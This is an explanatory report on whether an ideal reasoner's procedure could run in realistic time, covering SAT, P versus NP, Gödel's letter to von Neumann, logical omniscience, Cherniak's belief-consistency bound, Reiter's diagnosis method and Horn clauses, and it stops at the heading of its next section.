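# Can ideal reasoning run in realistic time? Computational complexity and general intelligence

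## What would an ideal reasoner do, and how is the cost of reasoning measured?

Computational complexity theory, a branch of computer science, studies how much time, memory or other resources a computer needs to solve a problem, and how that amount grows as the problem gets larger. It grew out of work in the 1930s by Alan Turing, Alonzo Church, Kurt Gödel and others on what a machine can compute at all. The theory is relevant to philosophers and economists because they often describe thinking in terms of an ideal reasoner, an imagined agent that draws every conclusion its information supports and then acts on it. Complexity theory offers a way to work out whether such an agent could run on a real machine in a realistic amount of time.

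*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, opens with a passage from Turing. Turing wrote that philosophers and mathematicians are prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately grasps all its consequences, an assumption he considered useful but false. Aaronson adds that a computer could in principle solve almost every problem people want to solve, and that the real question is whether it could do so efficiently.

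### The ideal procedure

In this report, the ideal procedure means deriving conclusions from first principles and checking every assumption those conclusions rest on, both alone and in combination with the others. First principles are the statements a reasoner trusts most and does not derive from anything else, such as the laws of mechanics or the rules of probability.

*From First Principles*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an everyday example of the appeal. Its author was designing a robot submarine for a school project when a teammate said it should be wide for stability. The author recognised the rule of thumb that low, wide things are stable, and worked out where it comes from. On a sports car or a catamaran, width lengthens the lever arm between the vehicle's weight and the wheel or hull that supports it, and a low build makes the tipping point harder to reach. A submerged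 submarine has no tipping point. It behaves like a pendulum, with some drag, hanging from the centre of its own volume, so it stays upright because its weight sits below that centre, and width does not help. The post also describes an experienced hobbyist who advised a beginner to hold the soldering iron underneath the work because heat rises. Hot fluid does rise through cooler fluid, but in soldering most of the heat is conducted through molten metal, so the position of the iron hardly matters.

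The submarine story involves three tasks. Deriving consequences means inferring new statements from trusted ones, here from gravity and buoyancy to the pendulum. Checking assumptions means finding out whether the statements are true of the case at hand and whether they can all be true together. Choosing an action means comparing the consequences of each option and taking the best, as the students had to do when they settled on a hull.

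They examined only one rule, though, and the author was content to stop at Newton's laws. The author estimates that even a check on that scale can take two seconds or as long as a day or two, and advises using a quick approximation for hard cases and returning to them later. One commenter doubted that the method extends much further, writing that many truths cannot feasibly be rederived and that quick derivations tend to hide simplifying assumptions. The ideal procedure allows neither quick approximations nor derivations that hide assumptions, because it covers every assumption and every combination of them.

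### Five parts, thirty-two robots

Checking the combinations takes a lot of computation, and a small puzzle shows why. Suppose the team must decide which of five parts to put on the robot: an arm, a camera, a sonar, a second battery and a tether to the surface. The choice must satisfy six constraints.

1. The robot carries an arm, a camera or a sonar (or several of them).
2. The arm and the second battery do not both fit.
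3. The robot has a second battery or a tether (or both).
4. If it has a tether, it has a camera.
5. If it has a camera, it has a second battery.
6. The sonar and the second battery do not both fit.

Each part is a variable with two possible values, true (on the robot) or false (left off), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possible robots. Reasoning is quicker than trying them all. Suppose the team leaves the second battery off. Then the robot needs a tether, a tether requires a camera, and a camera requires the second battery, which contradicts the assumption. So the robot must have the second battery. That rules out the arm and the sonar, and since the robot must carry at least one instrument, it carries the camera. The tether is optional, so two of the 32 robots meet all the requirements.

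This is an instance of SAT (short for satisfiability), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every constraint in a list. In the standard form, each constraint joins its parts with "or", so "if it has a tether, it has a camera" becomes "no tether, or a camera". When every constraint has three variables, as the one about the arm, camera and sonar does, theorists call the problem 3-SAT.

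A seventh constraint says that the camera and the second battery together are too heavy. No robot satisfies all seven constraints, but if any one is removed, the remaining six can be satisfied. Someone who tested the constraints singly, in pairs, or even six at a time would find no conflict, which is why assumptions have to be checked in combination. If the variables represent statements about the world and the constraints represent a reasoner's beliefs, SAT is the problem of deciding whether those beliefs are consistent. In this simple kind of logic, derivation comes down to the same problem, because a conclusion follows from a set of premises exactly when the premises and the denial of the conclusion cannot all be true.

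### How the work grows

Complexity theorists measure running time against input size, written n, which is the length of the problem's written description. In the robot puzzle, the number of parts is a good enough measure of n. A running time is polynomial if it grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n², and exponential if it multiplies by a constant factor each time n increases by one, as 2ⁿ does. Checking every pair of parts for a clash takes on the order of n² steps, while checking every possible robot takes 2ⁿ. On a machine that performs a billion steps per second, the two compare as follows.

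| n | n² steps | Time | 2ⁿ steps | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 microseconds | 1,024 | 1 microsecond |
| 50 | 2,500 | 2.5 microseconds | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10 microseconds | 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 40 trillion years |
| 300 | 90,000 | 90 microseconds | 2.0 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |

Trying every robot with a hundred optional parts would take nearly three thousand times the age of the universe, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts at about 4.5 × 10²⁰ milliseconds. Even a machine a million times as fast, which would get through fifty parts in about a second, would need about two weeks for seventy. Aaronson compares the gap to the one between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

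Theorists usually state the computing resources a problem requires for the worst case, the hardest input of a given size. They do this because anyone can make a method look fast on a handful of inputs by solving those in advance and storing the answers, so the easy cases reveal little about the problem itself. The drawback is that the hardest inputs may look nothing like the ones people meet. The encyclopedia gives the example of Tetris, where researchers proved that certain questions about the best possible play are as hard as some notorious logic problems by encoding those problems as sequences of falling blocks. Because they designed the sequences to be hard, the proof doesn't show how close to perfect a person can get with the random blocks of the actual game.

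### P, NP and reductions

P is the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can find in polynomial time, and NP is the class whose solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. (The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial".) SAT is in NP because the team can check a proposed robot by going through the list of constraints. A completed Sudoku or jigsaw puzzle is similarly easy to check. Everything in P is also in NP, and the P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, so that every solution that is easy to check is also easy to find. The easy check applies only when the answer is "yes". One working robot proves that the constraints are consistent, but there is no obvious, equally short way to prove that a long list is inconsistent.

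Theorists compare problems using reductions. A reduction is a fast translation that turns any instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer. For example, the problem of colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match can be reduced to SAT. Each country gets three variables, "red", "green" and "blue", and a constraint that at least one of them is true. Each shared border gets three constraints, which forbid the two neighbours from being both red, both green or both blue. A map of fifty countries becomes a SAT problem with 150 variables, and any assignment that satisfies it gives a colouring. A fast method for SAT therefore gives a fast method for colouring maps.

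In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently found that every problem in NP can be translated into certain problems, including SAT, much as the map problem was. A problem with this property is called NP-hard. It is at least as hard as everything in NP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can handle its worst case unless P equals NP. An NP-hard problem that also belongs to NP is called NP-complete. Map colouring is NP-complete too, because SAT can be translated back into it. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) puts the number of NP-complete problems in the tens of thousands. His example is finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other, for which nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

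Theorists believe some problems are harder still. PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. It contains all of NP, because a machine can try candidate solutions one after another and reuse the same memory for each. It also contains many problems of choosing an action against an opponent, such as deciding whether the first player in a game of limited length can win however the opponent replies. A machine can decide this by exploring one line of play at a time and remembering only the current line.

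Undecidable problems are harder than all of these, because no algorithm that always halts can answer every instance correctly. In the 1930s Church and Turing showed that deciding whether a given set of axioms proves a mathematical statement is undecidable. The problem becomes decidable if the length of the proof is limited. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson discusses, Gödel considered how to decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can do this by testing all 2ⁿ strings of n bits, but Aaronson remarks that with n at 1,000, the universe would have decayed into black holes and radiation before the search ended. A finished proof is easy to check line by line, so the problem is in NP, and it is also NP-complete. Gödel saw that if a machine could solve it in time close to n or n², the machine could replace the mathematician's mental effort on yes-or-no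 questions, apart from the choice of axioms.

### Why polynomial time stands for feasible

Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time. This is called the Cobham–Edmonds thesis, after Alan Cobham and Jack Edmonds, who argued for it in the 1960s. Part of the case for it is convenience. The exact number of steps depends on details such as how a machine's memory is laid out, but almost none of these details change whether a problem takes polynomial or exponential time, though quantum computers may be an exception. A polynomial-time algorithm that calls another as a subroutine also still runs in polynomial time.

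Cobham gave a more surprising argument in 1965. He listed some functions that anyone would agree are easy to compute, including addition and multiplication, and rules for building new functions from old ones, without mentioning machines or running times. The functions built this way are exactly those that a machine can compute in polynomial time. Aaronson admits that the list seems to build the answer in, through one rather odd function and a size limit in one of the rules. Later researchers found purely logical definitions of the same class that avoid this problem.

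An obvious objection is that a polynomial algorithm can be slower in practice than an exponential one. At n = 100, an exponential algorithm that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps finishes after about one step, while a polynomial one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps needs 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰. The polynomial algorithm does not become faster until n passes roughly 31 trillion. Fortnow's Facebook example has a similar problem. If the group size stays fixed at 300, trying every group among n users takes on the order of n³⁰⁰ steps, which is polynomial but impractical; the problem is NP-complete only when the group size is part of the input. Some growth rates also fall between polynomial and exponential. Two to the power of the square root of n eventually outgrows every polynomial, yet at n = 300 it comes to about 164,000 steps, which take a fraction of a millisecond on the machine in the table.

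Defenders of the thesis answer that such cases are very rare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* report that, for all but very few problems known to be in P, researchers have found an algorithm with a running time of c × nᵏ, where c is below 1,000 and k is below 7. These bounds still allow impractical running times. With c close to 1,000 and k equal to 6, a problem of size 300 would take the billion-step machine 23 years. Aaronson treats the good fit between "polynomial" and "practical" as an empirical fact that still needs an explanation, and he concedes that a claim about growth as n goes to infinity implies nothing about any particular n. Membership in P is therefore decent evidence that a task is feasible, and NP-hardness is a warning about its worst case, but working out how long a given job will take requires examining that job.

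### Where P versus NP stands

As of December 2026, nobody has proved or disproved that P equals NP. Basu and Sabin (2026) report in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous* that most computer scientists believe the two are different. Some of the evidence for this comes from industry. Aaronson observes in *Reasons to believe* that for a few problems, such as testing whether a number is prime, programmers had methods that were fast in practice long before theorists proved the problem tractable. Industry has wanted fast methods for NP-complete problems just as badly, but the ones it found worked well only on some kinds of input.

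After Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture than P ≠ NP, Aaronson lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 per cent. On 23 November 2026 each company released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had treated as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s, and he raised his confidence to 96 per cent (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). The next day OpenAI proved a lower limit on the computation needed to multiply matrices, a problem he had never expected to be much easier than P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, wrote that for the first time he felt a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

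Fortnow disagrees. He is just as sure that P ≠ NP, but on 3 December he wrote that he does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine. A proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, including every possible setting of the weights in a neural network, and he sees no good way to do that. A reader replied that the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, also required ruling out every possible arrangement, and that mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques unknown when Kepler posed it. The November results support the reader's point a little, since they also prove that no efficient method of a certain kind exists, although they cover narrower classes than "every algorithm".

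Fortnow also separates the formal question from the practical one, and the two could have different answers. P might equal NP, but only through an algorithm too slow to use. *Reasons to care*, a 2013 post on the blog Windows on Theory, gives the hypothetical examples of an algorithm that solves SAT in n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps and one that takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × n. The second running time grows only in proportion to n, but even the smallest input would take longer than the lifetime of the stars. Or P might differ from NP while SAT solvers and neural networks do well on the problems people actually have. Edmonds once interrupted a lecture on the history of the question to insist that only the practical version matters, and that in practice P ≠ NP is "true today but might become false in the future". Aaronson, who tells this story in *NP-complete Problems and Physics*, says that for every practical person who finds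 it obvious that P ≠ NP in real life, he meets another who finds it equally obvious that P = NP, because SAT solvers work so well.

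## Can every consequence be derived and every assumption checked?

The ideal procedure begins by deriving consequences, and the computation this requires depends on how much the reasoner's language can express. Propositional logic, the language of the robot puzzle, joins whole statements with "and", "or", "not" and "if". First-order logic adds "every" and "some", as well as names for things and the relations between them, so it can state the axioms of arithmetic.

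### What follows from what

No algorithm can determine in every case whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises in first-order logic. A computer can list all possible proofs, shortest first, and will eventually reach a proof of any conclusion that follows. If the conclusion doesn't follow, the search may run forever without ever ruling out a proof further down the list. Turing showed that no other method avoids this problem. First-order sentences can describe the running of any computer program step by step, so an algorithm that could always tell what follows could also tell whether any given program ever stops, which he had proved no algorithm can do.

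The hope for a general method was older than computers. Heinrich Behmann, who named the search for one the *Entscheidungsproblem* (German for "decision problem"), admitted in a 1921 lecture that the project "may seem like a hopeless, indeed ludicrous endeavor", according to *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*. Philosophers were slow to take in the proof that no such method exists. Cherniak (1988), in *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, pointed out that standard models of rationality require an agent to determine, in finite time, whether any given sentence follows from its premises, which Church had proved impossible half a century earlier. Cherniak, himself a philosopher, was surprised that he could find no previous discussion of the conflict.

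Propositional logic is more manageable, because a truth table always gives an answer. The table has one line for each way of making the basic statements true or false, so n basic statements need 2ⁿ lines. A conclusion follows if no line makes the premises true and the conclusion false. One such line is enough to show that the conclusion does not follow, so a "no" answer has a short check, whereas in SAT a "yes" answer does. Problems whose "no" answers have a short check form the class coNP. Deciding whether a propositional formula is valid, meaning true on every line, is coNP-complete, which means that every problem in coNP can be translated into it. A formula is valid exactly when its denial cannot be satisfied, so a polynomial-time method for deciding validity would also solve SAT, and no such method exists unless P equals NP.

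Most theorists also believe that NP and coNP are different. If they are right, then in any system whose proofs a computer can check quickly, some valid formulas have no short proof. Even a reasoner who correctly guessed that such a formula is valid couldn't write down a derivation of manageable length in that system.

Listing every consequence is impractical even when deciding each one is easy. Two of the 32 possible robots met the six original constraints, so any statement about the five parts that is true of both robots is a consequence of the constraints. Such a statement can be either true or false of each of the other 30 robots, which gives 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824, consequences that differ in meaning. Most are useless, such as "the robot has a camera or an arm". With ten parts and two robots that meet the constraints, the number would be 2¹⁰²², far more than the number of atoms in the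 observable universe. The most one can reasonably expect of a reasoner is that it can decide, on request, whether any particular statement follows.

### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

On 20 March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann about how fast a machine could answer such requests (Gödel, 1956, *Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann*). He defined φ(n) as the number of steps a machine needs, on the worst first-order formula, to determine whether the formula has a proof n symbols long, and asked how quickly φ(n) must grow for the best possible machine. The letter came to light around 1989, and *Von Neumann, Gödel and complexity theory* (Urquhart, 2010) describes its question as arguably the first formulation of P versus NP. Von Neumann had himself asked the logician J. C. C. McKinsey in 1949 about the complexity of a known decision procedure for elementary algebra and geometry.

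Gödel thought it quite possible that φ(n) grows only in proportion to n or n². He could establish only that it grows at least in proportion to n. He also knew of problems where a good method takes about log N steps instead of searching through N candidates. If the candidates are strings of n bits, log N is n. One of his examples is deciding whether any perfect square leaves remainder a when divided by a prime p. Trial and error means squaring one number after another. Quadratic reciprocity, a theorem about such remainders, allows a mathematician to swap the two numbers and reduce them repeatedly until the answer is obvious. For a prime of a hundred digits, this cuts up to 10¹⁰⁰ trials to some hundreds of steps.

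Gödel wondered whether testing a number for primality could be sped up in a similar way. It can, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* dates the proof to 2004. No similar speed-up is known for proof search. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II* (Buss, 1995) proves Gödel's lower limit and shows that recognising statements with a proof of a given length is NP-complete, even in propositional logic. A polynomial-time method therefore exists exactly if P equals NP. Nobody knows where the required time falls between growth in proportion to n and exponential growth.

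A fast method would take over the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The user would choose a length n greater than any proof a person could hope to find or read, then give the machine the conjecture and its negation in turn. If either has a proof of length n or less, the question is settled, and the machine can also produce the proof by checking whether one starts with a given symbol, then with a given pair of symbols, and so on. If neither has such a proof, then, as Gödel put it, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

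The difference between n and n² matters because a fully formal proof is usually much longer than the version in a journal. For proofs of a billion symbols, a machine that performs a billion steps per second would need one second if the method takes n steps and 32 years if it takes n². A proof that P equals NP might supply a method much slower than either. AI systems have recently proved several famous conjectures, but φ(n) depends on the formula that takes the most steps, so successes with particular theorems are weak evidence of how φ(n) grows.

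### Knowing everything that follows

Formal accounts of knowledge mostly ignore how much computation it takes to derive a consequence. In the standard approach, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka developed in 1962, an agent knows whatever is true in every situation it considers possible. If it knows some premises, they are true in all those situations, and so is everything that follows from them. The agent therefore counts as knowing every consequence of what it knows, a property called logical omniscience.

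In *Almost Ideal*, Dantas (2016) distinguishes two meanings of "ideal reasoner" that philosophers conflate: a reasoner with unlimited memory and processing, and a reasoner whose beliefs are consistent and include all their consequences. Unlimited capacity isn't enough for good reasoning, because it doesn't determine how the reasoner uses it. A reasoner that could draw inferences instantly might solve any problem with checkable answers by making a vast number of random guesses, a method Dantas considers a poor standard for finite reasoners.

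People are not omniscient in this sense. Aaronson notes that he can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win. He credits the philosopher Robert Stalnaker with the point that if people already knew all the consequences of what they know, they would gain nothing by thinking about facts they already have, which is most of what philosophers do. Defining a person's knowledge as a list of sentences allows for gaps, but it doesn't explain how people come to know things or why the gaps fall where they do.

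Another of Stalnaker's examples shows how hard it is to say what a person knows. Many people can work out in their heads whether 43 × 37 = 1591, since (40 + 3)(40 − 3) = 1600 − 9, but most of them would be stuck if asked for the prime factors of 1591. The two answers contain the same information, so it is unclear whether someone who can answer only the first question knows the factors.

A similar puzzle arises with very large numbers. In 2011 the largest known prime was 2⁴³¹¹²⁶⁰⁹ − 1, which has about 13 million digits. Nobody would say that describing a number as "the first prime after that one" breaks the record, even though the description picks out exactly one number. A program that tests one number after another is even certain to find it, because there is always a prime between any number and its double. Aaronson suggests that the difference lies in computing time. Given an exponent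 k, a computer can write out the digits of 2ᵏ − 1 in a number of steps proportional to the number of digits. For the next prime after 2ᵏ − 1, mathematicians had no method guaranteed to find it comparably fast.

On this view, a theorem could turn an unknown number into a known one. Cramér's conjecture says that the gap after an n-digit prime never exceeds roughly n². If someone proved it, a search for the next prime would be certain to finish quickly, so the description would count as knowledge of the number. Mathematicians can derive only a much weaker limit from the Riemann hypothesis, about n × 2^(n/2).

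Aaronson applies the same idea to knowledge in general. Much everyday knowledge, such as knowing Spanish or the rules of bridge, is the ability to answer an unlimited range of questions in a reasonable time. He proposes to describe what an agent knows by the families of questions for which it has a fast method. For example, a person can have a fast method for multiplying numbers but none for factoring them. Combining fast methods by Cobham's rules produces only more fast methods, so a reasoner can draw every consequence of those rules without becoming able to compute everything.

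Aaronson raises three objections to his own proposal. First, an agent that has every fast method would seem to have nothing left to learn, so the proposal also needs to explain how anyone knows which methods they have. Second, it is unclear which family a question belongs to. "Is 432,150 composite?" is hard when treated as a case of "is this large number composite?" but easy when treated as a case of "is this large number ending in 0 composite?", and a person will answer at once only if they notice the last digit. Third, chess on an ordinary board has a fixed size. Perfect play would take perhaps 10⁶⁰ steps, which is technically a constant, so the theory can't strictly explain why people who know the rules don't play perfectly. He concludes that complexity theory has not come close to solving the problem of logical omniscience, except in the limiting case where questions grow without bound.

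Some logicians instead represent the work of derivation in the language itself. In justification logic, "she knows A" becomes "t is her justification for A", where t records the steps of the derivation. Knowledge of a remote consequence then takes a long statement to express, and the length gives a measure of the work, but the agent still has to find t.

### Checking 138 beliefs

A logically omniscient reasoner also needs consistent beliefs, because it could derive any statement from a single contradiction. Suppose it believes both that the robot's battery is charged and that it is not. From "the battery is charged" it derives "the battery is charged or the Moon is made of cheese". Since it also believes the battery is not charged, it concludes that the Moon is made of cheese. The same steps work for any other statement. Cherniak observes that people avoid this because they leave many consequences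 undrawn and keep their beliefs in compartments. Cherniak (1981) had argued in *Minimal Rationality* that a creature with these limits still qualifies as an agent. An ideal reasoner has no compartments, so it must make sure that all its beliefs can be true together.

Cherniak worked out how much computing time it would take to check beliefs for consistency with a truth table. He was challenging a principle associated with the philosophers W. V. Quine and Donald Davidson, that anyone interpreting another person must treat that person's beliefs as consistent, apart from correctable confusions. He imagined an ideal computer that checks each line of the table in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for 20 billion years, his figure for the age of the universe.

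| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Diameter of a proton | 10⁻¹³ cm |
| Speed of light | 3 × 10¹⁰ cm per second |
| Time to check one line | 3.3 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds |
| Lines checked per second | 3 × 10²³ |
| Seconds in 20 billion years | 6.3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Lines checked in 20 billion years | 1.9 × 10⁴¹ |
| Lines in a table for 138 beliefs | 3.5 × 10⁴¹ |

The computer would be little more than halfway through the table. The beliefs have to be logically independent, meaning that the truth of some doesn't settle the truth of the others; otherwise the table would need fewer lines. The exact physical figures have little effect on the limit. Cosmologists now put the age of the universe at about 14 billion years, which lowers the limit by one belief, while a computer twice as fast would raise it by one. Elsewhere in the article, Cherniak estimated that an adult has about 100,000 items of general knowledge,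 the size of an encyclopedia, and another two million or so memories of personal events. The number of lines in a truth table for 100,000 independent statements would take about 30,000 digits to write.

This calculation rules out only the complete truth table. Other methods can be far faster on the same beliefs. Suppose a reasoner believes the first of 138 statements, disbelieves the last, and accepts 137 rules, "if the first is true, so is the second", "if the second is true, so is the third", and so on. The truth table still has 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines, but the reasoner can find the contradiction in 137 steps by following the chain. Similarly, one assumption about the battery eliminated most of the 32 cases in the robot puzzle.

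The cosmic figures apply only to the truth-table method. An argument against every method needs the NP-hardness of SAT and the assumption that P differs from NP, which together imply that no method checks all sets of beliefs in polynomial time. This result concerns the worst case as n grows, so it implies nothing about 138 beliefs in particular, and it does not rule out methods that take far fewer than 2ⁿ steps.

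The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science points out that it would be easy to build a system that checks any set of sentences small enough for human working memory. But checking a large set in small batches can miss a conflict. Cherniak puts the capacity of short-term memory at six chunks, one too few to catch the conflict among the robot puzzle's seven constraints.

### Which assumption is at fault?

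Reasoners learn that one of their assumptions is wrong more often from a failed prediction than from reviewing everything they believe. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis in isolation, because deriving a prediction also requires assumptions about the instruments, the surroundings and the rest of the theory. A failed prediction therefore shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the other assumptions is false, but not which. Quine extended the argument in 1951 to all beliefs, even those of mathematics and logic, and philosophers now call this the Duhem–Quine problem.

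Astronomers faced this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's laws predicted, and in 1846 Urbain Le Verrier rejected the assumption that no other planet was pulling on it. Observers found Neptune close to where he predicted. Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, and Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, but none existed. Albert Einstein showed in 1915 that the error was in Newton's law of gravity.

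The computer scientist Raymond Reiter turned the search for the faulty assumption into an exact procedure in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987). He had broken machines in mind, where each assumption says that some component works, but the method applies to assumptions of any kind. Suppose the robot team relies on these five:

1. The hull weighs 6 kg.
2. The battery weighs 3 kg.
3. The camera weighs 4 kg.
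4. The first scale is accurate.
5. The second scale is accurate.

The team puts the hull and battery on the first scale, expecting 9 kg, but it shows 10 kg. They put the camera and battery on the second scale, which shows 7 kg, as expected.

Reiter calls a group of assumptions a conflict set if they cannot all be true given what was observed. Assumptions 1, 2 and 4 form one, since an accurate scale would show 9 kg for a 6 kg hull and a 3 kg battery. Assumptions 1, 3, 4 and 5 form a less obvious one, which doesn't use the battery's stated weight. If the camera weighs 4 kg and the second scale is accurate, the battery must weigh 3 kg, which leads to the same conflict. These are the only two conflict sets that contain no smaller conflict set.

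A hitting set contains at least one member of every conflict set, so giving up all the assumptions in it removes every conflict. Reiter proved that the possible diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets, meaning those that would no longer be hitting sets if any member were removed. In this case there are four possible diagnoses.

| Assumptions to give up | What would explain the readings |
|---|---|
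| 1 | The hull weighs 7 kg |
| 4 | The first scale reads 1 kg too high |
| 2 and 3 | The battery weighs 4 kg and the camera 3 kg |
| 2 and 5 | The battery weighs 4 kg and the second scale reads 1 kg too low |

His algorithm finds them with six consistency checks, without trying all 32 combinations. It starts from a conflict set, say 1, 2 and 4, and considers dropping each member in turn. Dropping 1 alone makes the rest consistent, so 1 is a diagnosis, and so is 4. Dropping 2 leaves the second conflict, so the algorithm considers also dropping 1, 3, 4 or 5. It skips 1 and 4 because each is already a diagnosis by itself, and finds that "2 and 3" and "2 and 5" are the remaining diagnoses.

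Logic alone would have narrowed things down very little, because the readings exclude only five of the 32 combinations of assumptions that might be false. Getting from the remaining 27 to four requires a preference for giving up no more assumptions than necessary, which is sensible but is not a law of logic. More evidence also helps. If the team weighs the hull alone on the second scale and it reads 6 kg, a wrong hull weight can no longer explain all the readings by itself. A fault in the first scale is then the only single error that could, although three pairs of errors remain possible.

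Five assumptions make a small problem. With forty, the number of groups to consider grows as follows.

| Groups among 40 assumptions | Number | Time at one check per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 780 | 13 minutes |
| Triples | 9,880 | 2 hours 45 minutes |
| All subsets | 1,099,511,627,776 | about 35,000 years |

A computer that checked a billion subsets per second would take 18 minutes to check every subset of forty assumptions, but more than 36 years for sixty assumptions.

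A single check of all forty assumptions shows whether there is a conflict, because if they are consistent together, so is every subset. If they are inconsistent, forty more checks will isolate a conflict set. The procedure removes each assumption in turn and puts it back only if the conflict disappears without it. Each check is a SAT problem and may be hard, but at most 41 are needed.

Finding all the diagnoses, or the best one, is harder. Suppose the forty assumptions fall into twenty pairs, and the evidence shows that at least one member of each pair is false. Choosing one from each pair gives a diagnosis, so there are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, and listing them all takes at least that many steps. Finding a diagnosis with the fewest assumptions is NP-hard in general, even when all the conflict sets are known in advance. Richard Karp showed this in 1972, when he included the hitting set problem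 in a list of 21 NP-complete problems. Discovering the conflicts and deciding how best to resolve them therefore each add to the ideal procedure's running time.

### Revising beliefs

A reasoner that has found its conflicts must decide what to believe. One cautious policy, which computer scientists proposed in the 1980s, is to consider every way of keeping as many old beliefs as possible and accept only what follows in every case. Under this policy, the team can't keep any of its five assumptions after the first two weighings, because each is false according to at least one of the four diagnoses. It keeps only weaker statements, such as "the camera weighs 4 kg or the second scale is accurate".

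Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob compared this policy with several rivals in *On the Complexity of Propositional Knowledge Base Revision, Updates, and Counterfactuals* (1992). They asked how hard it is to decide whether a query follows from a set of beliefs after those beliefs are revised to account for a new fact. For most of the policies, this problem is complete for Π₂ᵖ, a class that theorists believe is harder than both NP and coNP.

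The extra difficulty comes from checking counterexamples. In ordinary derivation, one line of a truth table proves that a conclusion does not follow. Under the cautious policy, a counterexample is a set of old beliefs that could be kept without supporting the query. Checking it requires showing that no further belief could have been kept, and showing that beliefs are inconsistent is coNP-complete. No known method answers such queries in polynomial time, even on a machine that could solve any SAT problem in a single step. But if P equals NP, this class and the others all equal P.

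These results assume that the reasoner has already gathered the relevant beliefs. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that gathering them is the real difficulty. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), he described two features of how scientists decide what to believe. They judge a hypothesis partly by its effect on all their beliefs taken together, for example by whether it makes the whole simpler. And any established fact may turn out to bear on any hypothesis, so even botany might bear on astronomy. Botany did prove useful to astronomers, since cedar rings in Japan contain a jump in radioactive carbon from about the year 775, which most researchers attribute to a burst of particles from the Sun.

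A reasoner can't avoid this problem just by reviewing everything that changes. Fodor illustrated this by defining every particle in the universe as a "fridgeon" whenever his refrigerator is on. Switching it on therefore changes a fact about every particle, and a reasoner that updated all those facts would never do anything else. It has to ignore them, preferably without first checking whether each one matters.

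How much computation this adds depends on which of Fodor's two features is meant. The search need not be exponential just because any belief may be relevant. With 100,000 beliefs, Cherniak's estimate for general knowledge, a computer making a billion comparisons per second could compare a new fact with every belief in a tenth of a millisecond. It could compare all pairs of beliefs in five seconds and all triples in about two days. These times assume that the computer can recognise relevance, and recognising the relevance of botany to astronomy took new physics. Judging whole bodies of belief takes far more computation, since 100,000 beliefs allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ selections, and no known method reliably finds the best one without something like a search. Human memory is not set up for either task. Cherniak (1983) counted Quine's own picture of the belief system among philosophers' models that idealise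 the agent's memory.

### Languages in which checking is fast

A reasoner can make checking fast by restricting the kinds of statements it uses. The best-known restriction allows only Horn clauses, named after the logician Alfred Horn. A Horn clause is a plain fact ("the robot has a tether"), a rule with any number of conditions but a single conclusion ("if it has a tether, it has a camera"), or a prohibition ("it does not have both a camera and a second battery").

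A program can check a list of Horn clauses by starting with the facts and applying each rule whose conditions are all met. It adds each conclusion to the facts and repeats until nothing new appears, then checks whether the facts break any prohibition. Each rule needs to be applied only once, so with careful bookkeeping the time grows in proportion to the length of the list. Five of the seven robot constraints are Horn clauses. The exceptions are "an arm, a camera or a sonar" and "a second battery or a tether". A robot with no optional parts satisfies all five. If the team adds the fact that the robot has a tether, two steps show that it must also have a camera and then a second battery, which the seventh constraint forbids.

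Both exceptions offer a choice, which Horn clauses cannot express. If two robots each satisfy a list of Horn clauses, so does a robot with only the parts they share. Whenever it meets the conditions of a rule, both originals meet them too, so both have the part in the conclusion, and the new robot has it as well. A robot with a second battery and no tether satisfies "a second battery or a tether", and so does one with a tether and no second battery. A robot with only the parts they share has neither, so it breaks the constraint. Therefore, no list of Horn clauses about the five parts can express this constraint. Replacing "has a tether" with a new term, "tetherless", turns the constraint into the rule "if it is tetherless, it has a second battery", but it also turns "if it has a tether, it has a camera" into a choice between being tetherless and having a camera.

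A reasoner limited to Horn clauses can't record that a patient has one of two diseases without saying which. It can record that two assumptions are not both true and quickly check for contradictions, but finding the fewest assumptions to drop is NP-hard, even when every conflict involves just two. The fast check also depends on staying within propositional logic. Horn clauses with variables and functions, the basis of the programming language Prolog, can describe any computer program, so deciding what follows from them is again undecidable.

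## Do probabilities or approximate answers make the ideal affordable?

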